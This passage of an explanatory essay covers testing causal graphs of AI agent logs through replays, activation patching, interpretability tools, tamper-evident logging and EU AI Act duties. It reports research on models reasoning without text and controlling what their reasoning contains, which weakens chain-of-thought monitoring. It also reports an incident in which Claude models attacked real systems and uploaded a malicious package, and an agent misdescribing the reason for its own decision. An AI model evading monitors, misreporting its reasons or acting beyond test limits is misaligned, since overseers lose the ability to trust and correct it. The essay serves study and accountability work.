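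Reasoning from Anthropic's newest models is also tied to the account that produced it. If an outside auditor re-runs a client's log from an unlinked account, the server drops the reasoning and continues without an error. The replay would then mislead the auditor in the same way as one that loses the refund agent's suspicion.

An investigator can sometimes test whether hidden reasoning matters without reading it. With an OpenAI model that supports both settings, they could run the next turn many times with the earlier reasoning in the context and many times without it. A higher escalation rate with the reasoning would show that it had an effect, but not which part was responsible. Equal rates would be less informative, since the model might form the same suspicion again without it. This test may be impossible with Google's models because, according to Google Cloud's documentation, leaving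 out the signatures causes an error even at the lowest thinking level.

Some outside evaluators get more access. Davies and Bearman report that developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with METR for a risk assessment, and that Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators raw text for specific purposes. Davies and Bearman recommend such access for qualified third parties. An evaluator who can read the raw text can treat it as an event, and also as a report if its error rate is known. To test it as a cause, the evaluator also needs permission to edit the text and rerun the model.

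### Tasks that need the text

The case for treating a chain of thought as a cause is strongest when the model can't do the task without one. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems with a chain of thought and 30% without one. Having the text made the difference on at least 60% of the problems and at most 70%, the share the model fails without it. If the model could solve 85% without text, the range would be only 5% to 15%. Even in the first case, the comparison shows only that the model needed to write something, and it may not have followed the meaning of what it wrote.

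Developers can't run this comparison on every model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests to turn reasoning off.

Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers invest in monitoring chains of thought but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. Early evidence from OpenAI was encouraging. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and that monitors did much better when they could read chains of thought than when they saw only actions and outputs. *Monitoring monitorability*, the paper behind it, found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, did not materially reduce this benefit.

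A more recent OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their reasoning text contains. Models that predicted text more accurately after their initial training were better at reasoning without text, as were models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their reasoning text.

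These findings are compatible with the earlier one about reinforcement learning, because the earlier study measured whether monitors succeeded and the later one measured abilities that could help a model evade them. Wang, Low and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

Tests of released models show the same trend. GPT-6 Astra solved much harder mathematics problems without writing out its working than earlier models could. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra through its chain of thought. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning is still legible and informative.

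AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网 reports. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

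A current model may not need to write any text to make the refund decision, since comparing a fraud score with a threshold takes a person only a few seconds. An agent that has to reconcile 200 invoices in different currencies is more likely to depend on what it writes. Mathematics problems don't show how hard it is for a model to judge whether a ticket is suspicious, so an investigator would still have to test whether the decision depends on the text. For a short decision, it makes sense to start with an arrow straight from the ticket to the action, and to add one from the text only if the tests support it. The investigator has to repeat the tests when the model changes, because a new version may no longer need text that the old one depended on.

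## Comparing the log's graph with the model's internal computation

A single arrow from the ticket to the escalation leaves out the model's computation between them. A language model passes its context through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An investigator with a copy of the model can read and change these numbers, and so can intervene inside the network as well as on the text around it.

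### Measuring causes inside the network

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose the refund agent escalates 90% of the time when the fraud score is 0.82 and 10% of the time when it is 0.10. An investigator could:

1. Run the model with the low score and save the activations for the score's tokens at layer 8.
2. Run the model with the high score, but substitute the saved activations at the same place.
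3. Measure the new probability of escalation.

If the probability falls to 30%, the patch has produced three quarters of the change that the low score itself would produce:

share of the effect = (90 − 30) / (90 − 10) = 75%

The context still contains the score of 0.82, so most of the score's influence must pass through the activations the investigator replaced. Repeating the test at other layers and tokens shows where that influence goes next.

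One activation mixes many pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network, is trained to separate them by approximating each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers label these patterns, called features, by reading the texts that activate them. For example, an activation might consist of four parts "possible fraud", two parts "refund" and a remainder that no feature accounts for. To remove the fraud feature, an investigator subtracts its four parts and lets the model continue. If the chance of escalation falls from 90% to 35%, the feature has an effect of 55 percentage points in that context. The label "possible fraud" is still an interpretation, and the remainder may also affect escalation.

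An attribution graph links features across layers for one prompt. Each arrow shows how much one feature adds directly to another. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) includes a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They needed this check because the arrows come from a simplified copy of the model, which may not compute the answer the way the original does.

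Without such a check, an internal graph can seem better tested than it is. Meherab and colleagues found that interventions chosen using their graph of GPT-2 Medium had much larger effects than random ones. But they set features to zero only in the linear equations they had fitted to the activations, not in GPT-2 itself. They also compared features that had many outgoing arrows with random features that often had none. Changing a feature with outgoing arrows will change something downstream in the same equations, so the result is weak evidence that those causal links exist in GPT-2.

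### When a coarse graph is right about a network

A usable graph has to leave out most of a network's detail. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, is a standard for deciding whether a simpler graph is still correct. The investigator first assigns each variable in the graph to a place in the network. The graph is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results:

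graph's outcome with V set to v = network's outcome with V's place patched to represent v

Suppose a graph of the refund agent has two yes-or-no variables, "large amount" and "high score", and predicts an escalation only if both are "yes". For a £180 request with a score of 0.82, it predicts an escalation. Setting "high score" to "no" changes the prediction to a payment. The investigator makes the matching change in the network by taking the activation at the place assigned to "high score" from a run with a score of 0.10 and patching it into the original run. If the model then pays, the graph has passed one test.

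The investigator also has to try interventions that should change nothing if the graph is right, such as setting "large amount" to "no" when the score is already low. Few graphs are right every time, so researchers usually report the share of interventions whose results match the graph's predictions.

Graphs with different levels of detail can all pass the patching test. A graph with only the amount, the score and the action has no internal variables to patch, so it is correct for any network that produces the right action for each amount and score.

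### Same behaviour, different computation

Two tiny networks show how much such a graph can leave open. Let a be 1 if the amount is above £100 and s be 1 if the score is above 0.7. Each network has one hidden value, h, and an output of 1 means "escalate":

- **Network 1:** h = max(0, a + s − 1), and the output is h
- **Network 2:** h = max(0, a − s), and the output is a − h

| a | s | h in network 1 | h in network 2 | Output of both |
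|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Network 1 detects that both conditions hold. Network 2 starts from the amount and subtracts an exception for large requests with a low score. Both networks give the same output for every input, so no number of logs could distinguish them, and neither could replays that change the amount or the score.

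Patching can distinguish the two networks. An investigator can save h from the run with a = 0 and s = 1, where it is 0 in both networks, and copy it into the run with a = 1 and s = 1. This changes the output of network 1 from 1 to 0. The output of network 2 stays at 1 because h was already 0 in that run.

The same argument applies to two language models whose output probabilities match in every possible context, including contexts with edited reasoning. In the refund agent, for example, odd wording might activate a single "suspicion" feature that leads to both the fraud check and the escalation, or two unrelated features, one for each action.

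*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a real case of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated the sum, while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Both methods give 95, so a reader of the log would have found a correct answer with a plausible explanation.

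### What capable behaviour does reveal

Experiments on behaviour can still establish a lot about an agent. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a mouse that moves left or right on an icy floor to reach some cheese. They find the arrows in their graph by intervening on variables, which include rules, such as how slippery the floor is, as well as events. If the mouse adapts to the ice, but stops adapting once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, an experimenter can conclude without examining its brain that it chooses its moves for their consequences.

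Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *General agents contain world models*. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action for each history and goal. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment, which gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose the fraud service answers 60% of calls, and the agent can aim for either "at most k answers in 100 calls" or "more than k". A competent agent will switch from the second goal to the first when k is about 60, which reveals the service's success rate. In general, if the true probability is P, the error in the recovered model is at most:

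√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as that agent. For P = 0.5, the error is then at most 11 percentage points with 51 sub-goals and 3 points with 501. For P = 0.01 and 51 sub-goals, the bound is 2 points, so an agent could satisfy it without distinguishing a rare event from an impossible one.

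The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules and a route from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. The refund agent meets neither of the last two conditions, because it can't see whether a customer is lying and its outputs involve random draws. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such agents, although the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate. Richens and colleagues prove that the theorem doesn't extend to agents that optimise only the immediate outcome of an action, because even a perfect agent of this kind can have a policy from which nobody can learn the environment's probabilities.

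This is consistent with the example of the two networks. The method uses only the policy, so it derives the same model of the environment from two networks with the same policy, however they compute their actions. "Contain" means only that someone could calculate the model from the agent's choices, not that any part of the network stores it. A log also rarely includes the data for this calculation, which requires the agent's actions under many specially designed goals rather than the ones users happened to set.

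### Patching and text editing on the same problems

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran an internal test and an external test on the same reasoning steps, so their results show how often the two tests agree. They wrote puzzles with invented names that required the model to follow a chain of two to six facts of the form "The r of X is Y". The model wrote down the name it reached at each step and then gave an answer.

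To test a step internally, the researchers changed one fact in the prompt so that the step would produce a different name. They saved the activations from where the model wrote that name, then patched them into the original run. A step passed only if the final answer changed to the name that the new step implied. For the external test, they replaced the name in the model's written reasoning and let the model continue.

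| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable puzzles | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
| Steps that passed the text-editing test | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Steps that passed the patching test | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Gap on matched steps | 11.4 points | 9.9 points |

For Qwen3-4B, 111 steps passed only the text-editing test and 14 passed only the patching test. The gap between the two tests was largest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points on puzzles with two facts and 6.6 points on those with six. Patching the same activations into a random position produced the predicted answer about 11% of the time, and patching after the model answered never did. The smaller model relied much less on its written steps as the puzzles got harder, with its patching score falling from 68.4% to 29.7%.

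Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how faithful the reasoning is, and recommend treating its scores as upper bounds. But patching may understate it. Editing the text changes a name at every layer, whereas patching at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. In a control, the researchers patched the fact in the prompt that the model needed to answer, and the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. Text editing scored higher than that, so some of the gap between the two methods probably comes from the limits of patching.

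The two tests also support different claims. If the model rereads an edited name and answers accordingly, the text caused the answer, and an arrow from the text to the answer is correct. Patching tests whether the activations at the written step carried the name forward. Agreement on about 85% of steps is encouraging for arrows from text to answer, but these were small models solving puzzles that required them to write each step down.

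### Features shared by the reasoning and the answer

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal features when it answers a question directly with those when it answers after a chain of thought. They used five open-weight models and four sets of questions. For each question, they found the features active at the answer in both cases, removed them from the direct run and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

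Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap predicted the size of the drop poorly. Among cases with above-median similarity between the two sets of activations, 54% had an above-median drop, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. An investigator who found that the same features were active during the reasoning and the answer would therefore learn very little about whether those features caused the answer.

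The result also depended on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drop in probability differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so two researchers who tested different layers could disagree about the same answer. In a case study, some features that affected the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

Even a large drop would not justify an arrow from the chain of thought to the answer. Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought, so the model didn't need one to reach those answers. The question could have activated the same features in both runs, which would make it a common cause of the chain of thought and the answer.

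### The internal graph is not a perfect yardstick

Treating the internal graph as the truth and scoring a log's graph against it would work only if researchers could agree on the internal graph. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested for such agreement on circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections that researchers identify as the explanation for one behaviour. The network was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

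Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, including how to switch off a connection, how to measure the effect and how to decide the circuit's size. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the network the behaviour came from and how many components it involved.

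The flip rate is the chance that two of these analyses lead to different claims:

flip rate = 1 − (pairs that agree / all pairs)

For example, if five of ten analysts name the early layers, three the late layers and two the middle layers, then 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 of the 45 pairs agree and the flip rate is 69%. Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The largest group of analyses (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the next largest (28.5%) to a few components in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

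Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to about 27%. That average includes 2,692 very large circuits, which all led to the same claim. At each smaller size, the rate was between 34% and 58%. When every analyst had to use the same measure of effect, the most influential of the seven choices, the rate was still 59.4%.

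Real circuits agreed more often than random circuits of the same size, so these figures don't mean that circuits are arbitrary. Mahale also tested only one small model on one task, and gave every combination of settings equal weight, although experienced analysts might avoid many of them. But if two analysts can reach contradictory conclusions about a single sentence completion, a mismatch between a log's graph and one internal graph could come from an error in either.

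The choice of nodes is unsettled too. Many internal graphs use features from sparse autoencoders, partly because researchers thought that neurons responded to too many unrelated things. Two studies from November 2026 dispute this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that short descriptions can capture what neurons do. A graph of neurons and a graph of features would have different nodes even if both were correct.

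Concept graphs built from outside the model can't be checked against a known correct graph. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues state that no correct graph exists for the process they study, so they test whether each concept's parents in the graph predict it well and whether the graph stays stable. A graph could pass both tests without matching the model's computation.

Some of the largest research teams have moved away from seeking complete internal accounts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully decomposing models into understandable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic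 Vision for Interpretability*.

### Long agent runs

In one such investigation, Anthropic used a log, replays and internal tools to study runs that lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Its assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. It repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that the internet it had reached was simulated.

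In its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic took the chain of thought largely at face value and said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In a causal graph, this claim is an arrow from the belief to the attack. Anthropic later tested the arrow by restarting the run just before the model committed to the upload and adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own account.

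The internal evidence came partly from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions can contain fabrications. A second tool measured how closely an activation resembled those that usually come before a given word. Together, the two tools gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its internal confidence.

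Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than it trusts the replays or the internal tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. It therefore used the internal evidence to supplement the other methods rather than as the standard for judging them.

None of these studies builds one causal graph from an agent's log and another from the model's activations during the same long run, then counts how many arrows match. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane come closest to counting matches, but their puzzles have at most six steps and involve no tools. Anthropic studied long runs, but its listed methods don't include building either graph.

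A run with 100 tool calls has 4,950 candidate arrows. Researchers could test a sample of them both by changing the earlier event in a replay and by patching that event's activations when the model chooses the later action. The two tests could disagree even if both worked perfectly. If the refund agent read a fraud score, wrote a summary of it to a file and later escalated because of the summary, changing the score would change the escalation. Patching the score's tokens at the moment of escalation might change nothing, because the score influenced that decision through the text of the summary.

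## Reporting the graph and keeping the record behind it

An arrow can pass one test and fail another, so anyone who publishes a graph has to report what each arrow means, where it came from, which test it passed, how uncertain the result is, and which hidden causes could still explain it. The table gives these for three arrows in the refund agent's graph. The second arrow comes from the 1,000 runs in which a suspicious agent escalated 80% of the time. The other two come from the single run with a score of 0.82, in which suspicion always led to an escalation.

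| | Score → escalation | Fraud check → escalation | Score → escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The score was in the context when the agent escalated | Running a check changes how often the agent escalates | A low score would have prevented this escalation |
| Origin | Instrumented | Inferred from 1,000 logs | Declared in the agent's note |
| Test | The stored context contains the score | No intervention, only a comparison of runs | 200 replays at 0.82 and 200 at 0.10, with the reasoning restored |
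| Uncertainty | Low if the log is complete | The gap is 48 points (± 5), but the effect could be anywhere from −26 to +74 | All 400 replays escalated, so an effect above about 2 points is unlikely |
| Hidden causes | Irrelevant, because the arrow claims no influence | Suspicion could explain the whole gap | Suspicion was enough by itself, which hides any influence of the score |

The same two events appear twice because the log supports one claim about them and the replays contradict the other. The third arrow should stay in the report, marked as contradicted, because deleting it would hide that the agent misdescribed its own decision. Replays that force or block the check before the agent writes any reasoning could still test the second arrow.

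In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a similar standard. Any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history needs either replays with that item changed or an estimation method validated against such replays. The second arrow has neither kind of support. They also want evidence that a test could have detected a difference. Their check of saved states caught all 45 errors they planted in single fields, but it could not detect a field missing from the saved state.

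An entry may also have to be marked "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. If the shop requires human approval for large refunds and the log has no approval field, the lack of a recorded approval is not evidence of a violation. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" that would report such gaps for a whole system.

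### Four levels of record

The entries in the form are only as good as the record behind them. Mahale (September 2026) works backwards from the causal estimates to the data they need, and sorts records into four levels:

- **Level 0:** a general description of the system, plus whatever events the company chose to log. Mahale calls this the level filed today.
- **Level 1:** an investigator can put the steps of one run in order.
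- **Level 2:** an investigator can re-run a step with a change.
- **Level 3:** the evidence can withstand a challenge from someone who disputes it.

For the refund agent, a level 0 record might show only that it escalated the ticket. Level 1 would add the score of 0.82 and the steps before it, and level 2 would allow the replay at 0.10. At level 3, a customer's lawyer could check that replay years later, even if another company ran the fraud service.

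Twelve requirements separate level 0 from level 3:

| Level | The record needs | This makes it possible to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A run identifier, step numbers, and the step whose output each step used | Hold everything before a step fixed, as every estimate requires |
| 1 | A type for each step, such as model call or retrieval | Choose a valid intervention |
| 1 | All inputs and outputs, or fingerprints of them with the content stored elsewhere | Compare a changed output with the original |
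| 1 | A fixed rule for scoring the outcome, with no model involved | Separate a step's effect from noise in the scoring |
| 2 | A key that reproduces each random draw, whatever the context | Estimate total effects with fixed randomness |
| 2 | The probabilities behind each draw | Estimate mediated effects more precisely |
| 2 | The versions of the model, software and hardware | Distinguish a change in the agent from a change in the server |
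| 2 | A label on each tool stating whether it is safe to repeat | Avoid paying a customer twice, and report which steps nobody could replay |
| 2 | The outside data each tool read, and when | Run both versions in the same world |
| 3 | Run records kept as long as the technical documentation | Estimate effects when a dispute starts late |
| 3 | One party holding the whole record, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds what | Trace effects across companies |
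| 3 | Effects reported with their signs, and the share of cases where a ratio was undefined | Recognise when direct and mediated effects oppose each other |

No provider has tried to meet these requirements, and Mahale estimated the overhead by reasoning rather than measurement. Six of the twelve requirements change only what a provider records about each step or result. The key for random draws adds no overhead if developers design it in, but they can't add it after a run.

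The first requirement suits ordinary software better than a language model, which receives its whole context at every step rather than the output of a single earlier step. Level 2 also combines two kinds of replay. An investigator who forces the fraud check in some replays and blocks it in others can use fresh randomness, so that test needs neither the key nor the probabilities. Companies that rent a hosted model probably can't get either one, but they could still run this test. They would need to record whether each replay restored the encrypted reasoning, since losing it can create a false arrow in the graph.

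### Making a log hard to alter

None of this helps if someone can quietly edit the record after an incident. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that exposes such edits. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change completely if even one character of the data changes.

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the fraud score in entry 3 from 0.82 to 0.28, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. A hash chain alone can't reveal a change to the last entry, because no later entry stores its hash. It also can't stop someone who controls the whole log from hiding a change by recalculating every later hash.

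The recorder therefore combines the hashes of every 100 entries into a single one, called a root, and links each batch to the one before:

published root = hash(root of this batch, previous published root)

It then publishes the 32-byte root hash on a public blockchain. If an operator later rewrites the log, the new root won't match the published one. An auditor can also check one entry against the root using about seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 entries.

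Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

| Tampering | Hash chain | With batches | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordered entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second, consistent version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

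Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 at the assumed fees. At one event per second, an attacker who took over the machine could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log.

A digital signature adds proof of who wrote an entry. If the fraud service signs its result, the shop can't later invent a different score. But the shop could still sign two versions of its log with its own key, so an outside copy or a published root is still useful.

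#### A trustworthy log can contain a false reason

The recorder's "intent" field holds only the tool call that the model proposed and its arguments. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the chain of thought. They argue that reasoning text varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. For the refund agent, the field would record the proposed call to escalate the ticket, but not any suspicion behind it.

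Adding the agent's note would not solve the problem. The hash would prove that the agent wrote "escalated because of the fraud score" and that nobody changed the sentence afterwards, but the sentence would still be false.

Hash links are also easy to mistake for causal arrows. Each link connects an entry to the one the recorder wrote just before it, so it establishes only their order. In one test, the researchers perfectly reconstructed what they call a causal chain, and they say plain logs fail at this because they lack the hash links that join events into a sequence. The recorder also can't guarantee that the log is complete, because if an action bypasses the recorder, the remaining entries will still pass every check.

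### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties to log and explain apply to "high-risk" systems. One group of these, listed in the Act's Annex III, includes systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of the duties but not others, which leaves these dates for Annex III systems:

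| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 73 | The provider investigates a serious incident after reporting it | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | The deployer explains certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 |

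For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as safety components, the logging and retention duties start on 2 August 2028.

Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. A lender could therefore comply without recording which retrieved document or tool result led its agent to refuse a loan.

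The retention period is also short. Providers have to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so after six months an investigator might have a detailed diagram of the agent but no record of the run in dispute.

Article 73 comes closest to requiring a causal investigation. Mahale notes that until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Investigators who want to replay an incident should therefore work on a copy. The article does not specify what records the investigation needs. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025. It has not published the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to at least May 2026.

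Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank might satisfy it by explaining that an agent recommended refusing the application, that an employee confirmed this, and that the main factor was the applicant's debt. The bank would not have to show which step inside the agent produced the recommendation.

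The amending regulation makes it somewhat uncertain how useful this right is in the sixteen months before the logging duty begins, because it also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Under its new wording of Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt existing lending agents from Articles 73 and 86 as well, though regulators or courts may read it differently.

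### The draft logging standard

A technical standard could fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent a draft, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, to its members for comment on 28 May 2026, and the comment period ended on 20 August. Publication is forecast for 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duty begins. Following the finished standard would create a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

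Anyone can buy DIN's edition of the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from €90.50, and a long sample is free, although Mahale writes that drafts at this stage are not public. In the sample, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent could meet that test even if the cause of a particular decision remained unknown.

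The draft goes further than the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. If a harm would be irreversible, the company has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also builds on the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which supplies the technical specification. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft but was not yet finished.

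### What a fuller record costs

Most of the extra storage comes from a few of Mahale's requirements. At 512 bytes per event, a run with 100 tool calls takes about 51 kilobytes in the flight recorder. Recording the probabilities from which each token was drawn takes far more space. With two bytes for each of 100,000 possible tokens, a run that produced 50,000 tokens would need 10 gigabytes. A company could store a summary of the probabilities or leave them out, but the margins of error on mediated effects would then be wider.

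Privacy is harder to trade off, because the details needed for a replay are often personal. The refund agent's record would contain the customer's messages and order history, and perhaps a written suspicion of fraud that was never justified. Mahale recommends keeping run records for ten years, the same period as the documentation, but acknowledges that this raises an unexamined question under EU data protection law, which limits how long companies may store personal data.

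Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the exposure by keeping only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the main log. They encrypt the full content and store it elsewhere, with a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the content of the rest.

Destroying a key could also erase a customer's data, but deleting an event's key alone achieves nothing, because the software can recalculate it from the key for the whole batch. The software calculates the batch key from a master secret, so a company that kept the secret could recreate both keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this kind of erasure satisfies the law. If it works, it also destroys evidence. The hash still proves that a ticket existed, but nobody can replay the run without the ticket's text.

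Providers that withhold reasoning to protect it from competitors could use a hash as a partial compromise. The provider could store the raw chain of thought, give the deployer only its hash at the time of the run, and disclose the text to an approved investigator after a serious incident. The investigator could then check the text against the hash to confirm that the provider had not rewritten it. This would work only if the provider kept the text long enough.
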